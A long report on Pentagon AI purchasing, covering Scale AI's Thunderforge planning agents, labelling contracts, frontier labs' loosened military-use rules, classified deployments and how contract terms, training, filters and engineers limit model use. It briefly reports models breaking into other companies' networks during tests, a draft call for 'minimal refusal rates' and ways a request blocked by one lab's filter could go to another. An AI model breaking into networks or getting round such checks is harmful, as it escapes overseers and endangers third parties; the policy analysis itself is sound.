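Military work began as an extension of the companies' labelling business. Scale's labelling for the Army has been worth more than $100 million since 2021. In January 2022 the company announced an agreement with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the CDAO later absorbed. The agreement had a ceiling of $249 million. The Pentagon often sets a single ceiling for many suppliers, so Sacra's *Scale's $249 million DoD Contract* reads too much into the figure when it treats it as a sign that Scale was becoming part of the military's infrastructure.

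Scale's current agreement with the Pentagon covers more than labelling. In September 2025 the CDAO signed an other transaction agreement for production with Scale, capped at $100 million, and in May 2026 it raised the cap to $500 million. Harris (2026), Scale's head of defence, explains in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that any part of the Pentagon can use the agreement to buy any Scale product without a new competition. Harris lists labelled data and software for building vision models, a platform for adapting language models, and Donovan, a program that searches and summarises documents for intelligence and operations staff. All of them run on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks.

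Scale attributes the increase to demand. Its head of public-sector business, Dan Tadross, told Bloomberg that the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the first deal (Bloomberg Government, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). Harris says customers include parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, but gives no total for their orders. The fivefold increase shows that the CDAO expects to buy much more, but doesn't show how much it has already bought.

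The terms also favour Scale over its rivals. Buyers get volume prices that the CDAO has already negotiated, and the CDAO pays part of the bill for some projects, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026). Harris says, plausibly, that these prices are much better than a unit could negotiate alone. But an Army office would have to run a competition and pay full price to hire an equally good rival. The arrangement saves each buyer time by making it less likely that anyone will compare suppliers. It should also survive the CDAO's renaming, since the Pentagon said that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

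### Thunderforge

In March 2025 DIU chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a prototype that uses AI to help plan military operations. Its first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, and European Command. Anduril supplies simulation software and Microsoft supplies language models. DIU and Scale did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025).

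Planning at such a headquarters involves a lot of clerical work. Staff officers have to find out which units are ready, how much fuel and ammunition is in store, and how much weight the bridges on a route can bear. This information is in old computer systems that don't work together, so collecting it can take hundreds of hours. Thunderforge is meant to do much of this work with agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a series of steps using other software.

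Suppose planners want to move a brigade to a port. One agent could pull the brigade's equipment list and the shipping timetable from separate databases. A second could check whether the bridges can bear the tanks' weight, and others could look for problems that a naval or intelligence officer would raise. The system would then simulate several versions of the plan and draft a comparison for the staff to review. Scale AI's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* describes a more ambitious version in which agents run thousands of simulations overnight and update plans as the battle changes.

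These ambitions change what human oversight means. At launch, Scale promised in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) that the agents would work "always under human oversight". Tadross later said the aim was to move the operator from "in the loop", managing a single process closely, to "on the loop", judging the resulting options, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Scale argues that commanders who check every piece of data by hand will be too slow. But an officer who sees only the summary of a thousand simulations has to trust that the agents entered the right number of tanks in each one.

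Bryce Goodman, who leads the project at DIU, told IEEE Spectrum that a language model might produce a convincing plan that, on closer inspection, sends a warship through Australia. A staff officer would notice that immediately, but someone would have to check the bridge to catch a plan that assumes it can carry 70 tonnes when its limit is 50.

Indo-Pacific Command tested some of the Thunderforge software in June 2025 and planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of that year's Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, calling language models "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare". Stephenson's superior, Admiral Samuel Paparo, justified such work with the usual arms-race argument, saying, "We're in a race,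 and we'll win."

In the only published result, planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarises a Breaking Defense item about a Scale e-book, attributes the finding to "a leading defense research organization". The control groups strengthen the test, but the digest does not name the organisation, give the number of teams or explain who judged the quality.

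Scale's advertising also applies the figure too broadly. The 36% is for mission analysis, the stage at which planners work out what their orders require and what forces they have, before they devise and compare plans. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a promotion on Defense One's website, Scale uses it for strategic and operational planning as a whole. If mission analysis took a quarter of the total time, finishing it 36% faster would shorten the whole process by only 9%.

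Other military experiments suggest what a fuller account of Thunderforge should cover. Breaking Defense (2025) describes one in which AI tools produced battle plans faster than people did, but some of the plans would not have worked. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and an official expected later versions to make fewer errors. In the experiment with imitation data, some military participants had no experience with the electronic warfare equipment in the scenario and all were working with unfamiliar data, which would make almost any software look good by comparison. The 36% figure would be more informative if Scale or the Pentagon disclosed how experienced the control groups were and how many of the faster plans were usable.

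### Enabled Intelligence

The largest known military labelling contract went to a much smaller company. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) chose Enabled Intelligence for a programme called Sequoia, worth up to $708.3 million over seven years. Enabled, a Virginia start-up founded in 2020, specialises in labelling for classified systems. Its labels will help train Maven's vision models, among others. Enabled's partners include BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer, and Vantor, a satellite imagery company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*.

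Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* reports that Enabled beat Scale to the contract. The competition was conventional. NGA (2024) published its request for proposals on 30 September 2024, and the award came about a year later. Advocates of faster buying could fairly call that slow for a service the agency already knew it needed, but the process did not prevent a five-year-old company from winning against a rival with far more money. The award gave the NGA a single supplier for up to seven years, so Sequoia offers little more day-to-day competition than Scale's agreement with the CDAO.

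Spread evenly, the $708.3 million ceiling comes to about $101 million a year, or nearly $780,000 for each of Enabled's 130 or so employees. If the NGA orders close to the full amount, the company will have to hire many more people or pass much of the work to its partners.

### Who does the labelling

About 60% of Enabled's employees are neurodivergent, meaning they have conditions such as autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Peter Kant, the chief executive, told Observer that they are an "under-employed, highly qualified workforce" with an exceptional eye for detail and patterns. This is their employer's view, and employees' own accounts of their pay and conditions would be better evidence of how the company treats them.

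Most complaints about labour in this industry concern freelancers. Scale's Remotasks platform paid people in the Philippines, Kenya and elsewhere by the task. The Washington Post interviewed 36 of its Filipino workers in 2023, and 34 said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled their payments. Scale said that it was improving its payment system and that delays were very rare. In December 2024 and January 2025, American workers sued the company. Some alleged that it had underpaid them by treating them as contractors instead of employees, and others alleged that disturbing material had harmed their mental health. Scale denied breaking the law and said that workers could decline upsetting tasks. The US Department of Labor investigated the company's pay practices and closed the case in May 2025.

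Those complaints concern commercial projects. Scale's defence annotators work at a centre in St Louis, where the NGA has its western headquarters, and Harris says they train specifically to label military images. Clearance rules thus have the side effect of protecting American military labellers from competition with the worst-paid workers abroad.

In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had used Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing company, to label images for Project Maven. The freelancers drew boxes around objects in unclassified pictures, some for as little as a dollar an hour, and apparently did not know that the work was for the military. Workers who don't know this can't refuse on grounds of conscience the way Google's own engineers did. Paying by the box is also a risk for the customer, because workers have a reason to hurry and may label carelessly.

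### Supplier and examiner

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to run a new AI unit at Meta. The shares carry no votes, so Meta does not formally control Scale. Even so, OpenAI began to phase out its work with Scale. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports concern that Meta might learn about its rivals' models through Scale, which supplied their training data. Scale replied that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. It has since appointed Francis deSouza as chief executive.

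For the Pentagon, the main difficulty is that Scale also tests AI. Tangermann's *Pentagon Signs Deal to "Deploy AI Agents for Military Use"* reports that the CDAO hired the company in 2024 to test and evaluate language models. Scale had already adapted one of Meta's models for military use under the name Defense Llama. If Scale compares Meta's models with OpenAI's for the Pentagon, it is judging its largest shareholder's products against those of a customer that left. There is no public evidence that Scale has favoured Meta, but Pentagon officials reading the results have no easy way to rule it out.

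Thunderforge raises the problem more directly, because it uses Scale's own products. According to DIU's announcement, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, the system will use Scale's "agentic applications and GenAI test and evaluation expertise". Scale therefore builds the agents and helps to decide whether they work. Standard federal contracting rules restrict companies from evaluating their own products without safeguards. Those rules do not automatically cover other transaction agreements, so officials have to write the safeguards into these agreements themselves.

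Scale accepts part of the criticism. In its policy paper *Agentic Warfare*, it urges the government to build a strong capacity for third-party testing. It also has a practical defence, which Mohamed's *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* sets out for government customers in general. Scale's engineers build a set of test cases before they build the system, agree the scoring criteria with the agency, and score every later change against the same set. A regulator can rerun the tests independently. There is a good case for involving the supplier this closely, since the people who build a system often know best where it is likely to fail.

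Rerunning the same tests would expose a false score, but not a badly chosen test. If the test images have the same mistake about shadows as the training images, the regulator will get the same perfect result as Scale. Reusing one test set can also inflate scores. Mohamed says that engineers can typically raise a system's score from about 70% to around 90% by revising its instructions and testing again. Some of that gain will be real, and some may come from fitting the instructions to those particular cases. Only tests on cases the engineers have never seen can show how much of the gain is real.

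The Pentagon may also lack the data to make such cases. Toh and Ayoub question whether it has enough access to suppliers' proprietary systems to check them before purchase and monitor them in use. Their concern is about military AI in general, but it applies especially when the supplier has also labelled the data. The Pentagon could address this by owning the test images and having a different firm label them. For example, Enabled could label the images used to test Scale's detectors, and Scale could label those used to test models trained on Enabled's labels. But these two firms share a partner. In March 2026 BAE Systems, which works with Enabled on Sequoia, agreed to build Scale's products into combat vehicles and other military equipment, according to Janes.

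## What the leading AI companies agreed to do for the Pentagon

Scale AI could treat labelling military images as an extension of its existing business, but several developers of general-purpose models had to change their own rules before they could work for the Pentagon. Those rules had excluded much or all military work.

### Rules on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed the reference to the military, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. The new policy still prohibited customers from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI first said it had rewritten the page to make it clearer and easier to read. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, later added in an email that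 the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA. The second explanation is more convincing because the old ban was already clear.

Felix would not say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons in the narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, objected that the emphasis had moved from safety to compliance with the law, which permits much warfare. Two years later the Pentagon was demanding that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use".

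Google's pledge dated from 2018, the year of the protests over Project Maven. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Sundar Pichai had said that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google deleted both promises in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, it explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, like mobile phones, and that countries were competing to lead in it. The company wrote that democracies should lead, and should work with businesses that share their values to support national security. The post mentions neither China nor weapons, but its reasoning is close to the arms-race argument.

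Google replaced the pledge with a promise to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Google judges this balance itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so honestly, whereas anyone could have seen that a missile-guidance contract broke the old rule.

Anthropic made exceptions to its rules instead of rewriting them. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, for example to uncover sabotage campaigns or to warn of another country's military preparations. It argued that such a warning could leave time for diplomacy. The agencies still could not use Claude to design or use weapons, run disinformation campaigns, censor people or carry out malicious cyber operations. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*,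 a later Anthropic help page, adds domestic surveillance to the prohibited uses and says that, before granting an exception, the company considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has.

These published limits were much broader than the ones Anthropic defended against the Pentagon in 2026, which concerned only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Those narrower limits would not cover a missile that a person aims and fires.

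Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that responsible use of such models would promote global security and help establish the United States in the "global race for AI leadership". Gizmodo pointed out that the offer departed from Meta's own acceptable use policy, which banned military use, and came after China had put Llama to military use. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, it had little power to enforce the ban, which mainly affected people who chose to obey it. American defence contractors, with their lawyers and audits, were more likely to obey it than Chinese military researchers. In 2025 Meta extended the offer to key American allies. It was also developing wearable devices with Anduril to improve soldiers' perception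 and decision-making.

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI offered government customers engineers with security clearances, custom versions of its model Grok for national security, and models that would soon run on classified networks. It said the aim was to speed up work in healthcare, basic science and national security. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, notes that Grok was then under scrutiny for racist and antisemitic comments it had produced after an update, including one in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

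Google, Anthropic and Meta all defended military work partly by saying that democracies, or the United States, must lead in AI. Companies therefore used the arms-race argument to justify selling to the Pentagon, and officials used it to justify how they bought. It is harder to know whether it was also the companies' real motive, since each gained a new customer.

### Four agreements and very little money

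In June 2025, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to sign with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon said OpenAI would develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" but, as DefenseScoop reported, gave no details of the missions. On 14 July, the CDAO announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for a variety of missions (CDAO, 2025).

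The $200 million ceiling is a poor guide to what OpenAI has earned. According to the contract database HigherGov, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 when it signed the agreement. By the end of March 2026, it had extended the work by a year, to June 2027, and added one dollar, bringing the total to 1% of the ceiling. US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, had by then committed more money to OpenAI than the CDAO had. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports on this second agreement, worth $3.5 million, which HigherGov describes only as "AI platform training".

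Even the full $200 million would matter little to a large lab. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected annual revenue had reached $19 billion in March 2026. Spread over two years, $200 million would add about 0.5% to that. The prototypes' main value to the labs is that they may lead to production orders and let the labs see up close what the military wants.

### What the two sides exchange

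The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". The fullest account of the agreements is *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which The Intercept published in September 2026. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

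All four agreements also have a section on sharing information, which makes the labs advisers to the Pentagon as well as suppliers.

| What the Pentagon may give the labs | What the labs give the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets for military tasks | Access to their best language models |
| Briefings on missions and threats | Briefings on how the models perform and how they may develop |
| Its plans for adopting AI | Comments on its strategy for adopting AI |
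| | Forecasts of the risks of coming models |

A benchmark dataset is a set of tasks with known answers. Suppose the Pentagon gives a lab 1,000 intelligence reports and a list of the military units that expert analysts found in each one. The lab runs its model on the reports and counts how many of the units it finds. If one version finds 70% and the next finds 80%, the developers know their changes helped. A lab without such data can test its model on law exams and programming puzzles, but it has to guess how well the model reads a military report.

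The documents call this process "iterative refinement" and mention intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas for it. They also say that briefings on missions and threats may inform the "development / release of technologies", without limiting this to military versions of a model.

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined situation and decide what they would do. For instance, they might discuss how a headquarters should respond if its planning software started to give contradictory advice during an evacuation. Google is also to brief officials, in classified and unclassified meetings, on how America's adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on using AI responsibly.

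Much of this was already public in outline. When Anthropic announced its agreement in July 2025, it said it would fine-tune prototypes on the Pentagon's data, help anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI, and exchange technical insights and performance data. The documents give more detail and show that the other three labs accepted similar terms.

### Forecasts from the suppliers

The contracts also require the labs to predict the dangers of their own future models. The stated reason is that frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This makes some sense, because a lab works with a new model before outsiders do. If its next model will be much better at breaking into computers, the Pentagon would want to know before the release.

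Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, calls the arrangement "very concerning". She told The Intercept that the labs have so far offered little evidence in their forecasts and have stressed risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race and threats to human existence. She also doubts their competence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She would prefer independent assessments, because a company that judges the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest.

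Her point about competence can also be argued the other way, because the labs discovered and disclosed the break-ins themselves, which suggests that they know things about their models that an outside assessor might miss. The conflict of interest is a stronger objection. A lab has reason to play down the chance that its model will give a commander bad advice, and to play up the chance that China will soon have a better model, because that forecast would encourage the Pentagon to buy faster. Officials could limit the problem by treating the forecasts as one source among several and later checking how many came true, but the published passages don't require them to.

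### Engineers and redactions

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI defended it by saying that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models". The company also said that engineers with security clearances would help the government and that cleared safety researchers would be involved.

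Under the contract document of 27 February, those OpenAI engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, to help government employees install and use the system. An engineer at a headquarters might connect a model to a database of ship movements, or find out why it keeps misreading a certain kind of report. OpenAI could also learn how the military uses its product, although secrecy rules would limit what the engineer could tell colleagues without clearances. This clause appears in OpenAI's later agreement for classified networks, not in the original agreements of 2025.

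The government blacked out large parts of the documents before releasing them, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Pentagon added items to its purchase list as the project grew, but their descriptions are missing. In OpenAI's February agreement, a section headed "System Oversight" and another on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" are entirely blacked out. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the section on testing called for models with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI and the Pentagon say that version was only a draft.

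The documents on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published its findings. The missing section therefore doesn't establish that they agreed to less oversight.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies the military use of AI, told The Intercept that the documents were apparently the first to state explicitly how closely the labs work with the Pentagon. In her reading, company engineers are "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI professed firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after signing contracts that mention autonomous systems, which she said "casts some doubt" on those limits.

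The documents support her on how closely the two sides work together, but they are weaker evidence about killing. "Autonomous systems" can mean armed drones that choose their own targets or uncrewed supply boats, and a lab could work on the boats without breaking a promise about weapons. The redacted text may settle which meaning applies.

Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on the documents. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company's tools support "legitimate national security work", including cyber defence. He added that its signed agreement bans using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept discloses that it has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

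### How Claude reached classified networks

The Pentagon sorts its computer systems by Impact Level. Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for secret information. Level 7 is a semi-official name for systems holding the most highly classified material.

Claude became available at Level 6 in November 2024, well before the CDAO signed its agreements with the labs. Anthropic and Palantir announced that month that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud servers. Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies already approved at that level, so Anthropic did not first have to build its own approved environment. An intelligence officer could ask Palantir's software to summarise reports, and the software would pass them to Claude. The announcement said the model would help officials with urgent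 decisions, but they would keep the authority to make them.

Anthropic also built models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, and these run on Amazon's servers too. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Pentagon uses Anthropic's technology separately from Palantir to analyse imagery and other intelligence.

This history supports one premise of the arms-race argument, that commercial firms have technology the Pentagon lacks. It gives less support to the claim that purchasing rules kept the Pentagon from getting that technology. A frontier model was available for classified work four months before Hegseth's first directive on buying software, but there were few approved places to run it.

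### GenAI.mil

Most military work is not secret, and much of it is paperwork. The Pentagon set up GenAI.mil for this work, a website where military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It left out Claude because of its dispute with Anthropic.

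All three models on the site are approved for Level 5. The military's version of ChatGPT offers chat, file handling and custom assistants for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. Fortune (2026) reports that the typical tasks are document-heavy work in personnel, logistics and contracting, and that OpenAI will not train its models on the data.

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that by May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, out of more than three million with access. They had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. Even 99 million prompts would average only about 76 per user, or between three and four a week. Some people no doubt use the site all day, but the average suggests that many tried it a few times and stopped, or use it only occasionally.

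The Pentagon also says that GenAI.mil has cut many tasks "from months to days", but does not name any of them. The user numbers show that the military adopted the site quickly, but it will be hard to tell what the military gained until officials publish examples, with some measure of the quality of the work.

### Seven companies, or eight

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Reports from that day differ on how many companies signed. The morning's press release named seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the official release now lists eight. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies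 for classified work* (2026) counted six companies that morning because it treated Google separately, having reported Google's deal earlier in the week.

The Pentagon calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they supply different things. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are there largely for the servers and software that models run on, and Nvidia is best known for chips. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had well-known frontier models. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not publicly released any model. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details.

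Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", evidently referring to Anthropic. His argument is sound regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, since any supplier can raise its prices, go bankrupt or release a bad update. Adding suppliers does not by itself remove the dependence, though. Instructions and agents that work well with one model can fail with another, so staff have to retest them before switching.

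The official release says that the military will use the products for "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) says "lawful use". The announcements did not give prices or say when the models would be available. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked what the full terms were and whether they were the same for every company. She also asked how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of models before assigning them to a task, and why it had chosen Reflection. She complained that the Pentagon had offered Congress only the number of users as evidence of success.

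Her question about accuracy is directly relevant to the case for speed. OpenAI went from a first prototype agreement to a deal for classified networks in about eight months, very fast by Pentagon standards. If officials compared the models carefully in that time, publishing a summary of the results would be the easiest way to show that they had not sacrificed testing to move quickly.

### Use in Venezuela and Iran

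Officials have confirmed more about Maven's role in recent operations than about the role of the language models connected to it. The Pentagon's AI chief has said Maven played a part in the strikes on Iran. Claude was available in Maven at the time, but that doesn't show what Claude did. Staff might have used it to choose targets, summarise intercepted messages, or write the morning's briefing.

The most specific claim is a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, described by The Intercept, that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban on the company. The Intercept does not identify the newspaper's sources or quote any official confirming the report. Poulson also writes that Anthropic supplied the language model for Maven during the war. The claim is plausible, because Claude was already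 installed and the military could not have replaced it immediately, but it rests on press reports. "Target identification" could also mean anything from picking out a building to looking up its name.

There is much less evidence about Venezuela. Poulson mentions in passing that Anthropic provided "infrastructure support" for the American operation that seized President Nicolás Maduro. He gives no source and does not say what the support was, so this remains an allegation.

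The evidence linking OpenAI to the Iran war is also circumstantial. Poulson notes that Cyber Command attacked Iranian communications before the bombing began, while its $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI was in force. But the agreement is recorded as training, and no public evidence connects OpenAI's models to the attacks. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026, again despite the ban.

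On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Intercept reports that it killed 120 children. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. If he cannot find out whether the military used them in such a notorious strike, Anthropic can hardly check whether the military is following the company's usage policy.

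No public evidence shows that a language model helped to select the school. According to Poulson, CNN concluded that an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency record listing the building as a military target was at least partly to blame. An analyst working from that record could have made the same mistake without any AI. A language model using it will probably repeat the mistake unless someone has set up the system to check the record's date and compare the record with recent images.

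## How contract terms affect what a model will and will not do

A company that cannot see what the military does with its model has to rely on limits it set beforehand. Some are written rules, which work only if people obey them. Others are technical and apply to every user, though someone with enough access can remove them.

### Six places for a limit

| Where the limit sits | What it consists of | Who can change it |
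|---|---|---|
| Law | Statutes, court rulings and the Pentagon's own directives | Congress and the courts, or the Pentagon in the case of its directives |
| Contract | Terms that both sides sign | Both sides together |
| Usage policy | The supplier's rules for its customers | The supplier, unless the contract overrides them |
| Training | Refusals the model has learned | The supplier, or anyone else who holds the model's weights |
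| Filters | Separate programs that block or flag requests and answers | Whoever runs the system around the model |
| Staff and cloud access | Engineers who can watch, and servers the supplier can switch off | The supplier, as far as the contract and secrecy rules allow |

Suppose a Pentagon office has bought phone-location records from a data broker. An analyst gives them to a model and asks who was near 41st Street in Tulsa on 2 March. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, came up with this example while looking for gaps in OpenAI's contract. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026) quotes his analysis at length.

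The Pentagon reads the law as allowing the request. The government generally needs a warrant to demand such records from a phone company, but the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location data without one. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that the agency's lawyers had approved the purchases. Congress could ban them, or a court could rule against them. A military service can also restrict its own staff. Military Times (2026) reports that Navy guidance bars personally identifiable information from GenAI.mil, so a sailor who put the Tulsa question to ChatGPT there would violate the guidance. The Navy could lift that rule without OpenAI's approval.

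The contract could forbid uses that the law allows. OpenAI's wording of 27 February 2026 banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* points out that this left location records from data brokers "up for grabs". Three days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to extend the ban to "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On an ordinary reading, the extended ban forbids the Tulsa request.

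Carson shows how a hostile lawyer might still get round the March wording. It bans "surveillance" and cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and he argues that under that Act the word means intercepting communications. The wording also bans "tracking" and "monitoring", but both suggest following someone over time, and the analyst has asked one question about one day. Carson, who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, nevertheless thinks the wording is an improvement if both sides act in good faith. The hostile reading is strained, because the parties had no reason to mention purchased data if the ban never applied to it. But the Pentagon's lawyers would interpret the clause first, probably in secret.

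OpenAI's usage policy matters less here. The company could add a rule against locating people without their consent, but the Pentagon could reply that its contract permits all lawful purposes except those the two sides have specifically excluded.

OpenAI could also train the model to refuse. But the model receives only a table of phones, times and coordinates, which doesn't show whether the records came from a broker or were obtained under a warrant. Rescuers looking for tornado survivors might ask the same question, so a model that reliably refused the analyst would probably refuse them too.

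A filter is easier to adjust. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes new classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) that the company uses to block surveillance and weapons work on its own platform. OpenAI says it will run and update classifiers for the Pentagon, but it may not be free to block whatever it likes. According to Mowshowitz, who relies partly on private sources, the Pentagon and Anthropic both cared about the contract's wording because of a belief that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build filters that deliberately refuse lawful, otherwise safe requests. He does not vouch for that legal view, but if it is right, the March addition also gives OpenAI permission to filter out the Tulsa request.

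Finally, an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance might notice the request and object, and the company could end the contract over a breach. In a letter to Sam Altman on 23 March, Warren (2026) asked how much of the queries, data and answers such engineers can see on a network that strictly limits access to secrets. Two days later, Mark Warner and five other senators wrote to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI to ask whether these engineers have any way to alert executives without clearances (U.S. Senate, 2026). If they don't, they can't report a breach to the executives who could end the contract.

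The Pentagon could buy location records long before it had language models, but someone had to go through them. Anthropic argues that this labour, more than secrecy, has protected most people from scrutiny. In its tests, models read invented social-media posts, worked out which accounts belonged to the same person and sorted the people into categories. A typical file was about 37,000 words long, which would take a person roughly two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole task in about 11 minutes. Real posts are messier, so the model might do worse on them, but its speed would still make large collections of data more useful to whoever holds them.

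### "Any lawful use"

In the Department of War strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave both instructions, and banned models with "ideological 'tuning'", under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

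Hegseth did not argue for the clause separately from the memorandum's general case, which rests on the race for military AI. Officials later gave a more specific reason. Axios summarises it as the view that the department should handle national security under existing laws and regulations, and that a private company should not dictate it.

The argument against letting AI companies set the limits on military use is serious. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. OpenAI dropped its ban on military work in January 2024 by editing a web page, and a company could introduce a ban the same way, perhaps while a military headquarters was relying on its model. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that she found it worrying for corporations to make wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility,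 and she counts the design of safeguards among them.

Critics object that the Pentagon largely decides for itself what is lawful. Warren complained to Altman that the department appears free to use OpenAI's models in ways that harm civilians and civil liberties if it can make a plausible case for its conduct. Warner and his colleagues accepted rapid adoption as a legitimate aim, but called Hegseth's strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance. In their Senate letters, they cited the "routine sidelining" of military lawyers during lethal operations in Latin America, and said the clause exposed companies to unacceptable reputational risk and legal uncertainty. They agreed that Congress has the main responsibility for setting limits, but thought suppliers could reasonably insist on their own until it acts.

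The strength of the Pentagon's case therefore depends on how well other institutions check its legal judgements. Military lawyers, inspectors general, courts and congressional committees can do this in principle. A supplier's veto is a poor substitute for their oversight, but removing the veto makes that oversight more important.

Google has accepted terms similar to OpenAI's, according to an April 2026 Reuters report citing The Information. Its classified agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", with some restrictive language. Discussing the report, Fudan University observes that using several suppliers weakens each one's power to enforce its own policy. If one lab blocks a request, the military can send it to another.

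### OpenAI's published wording

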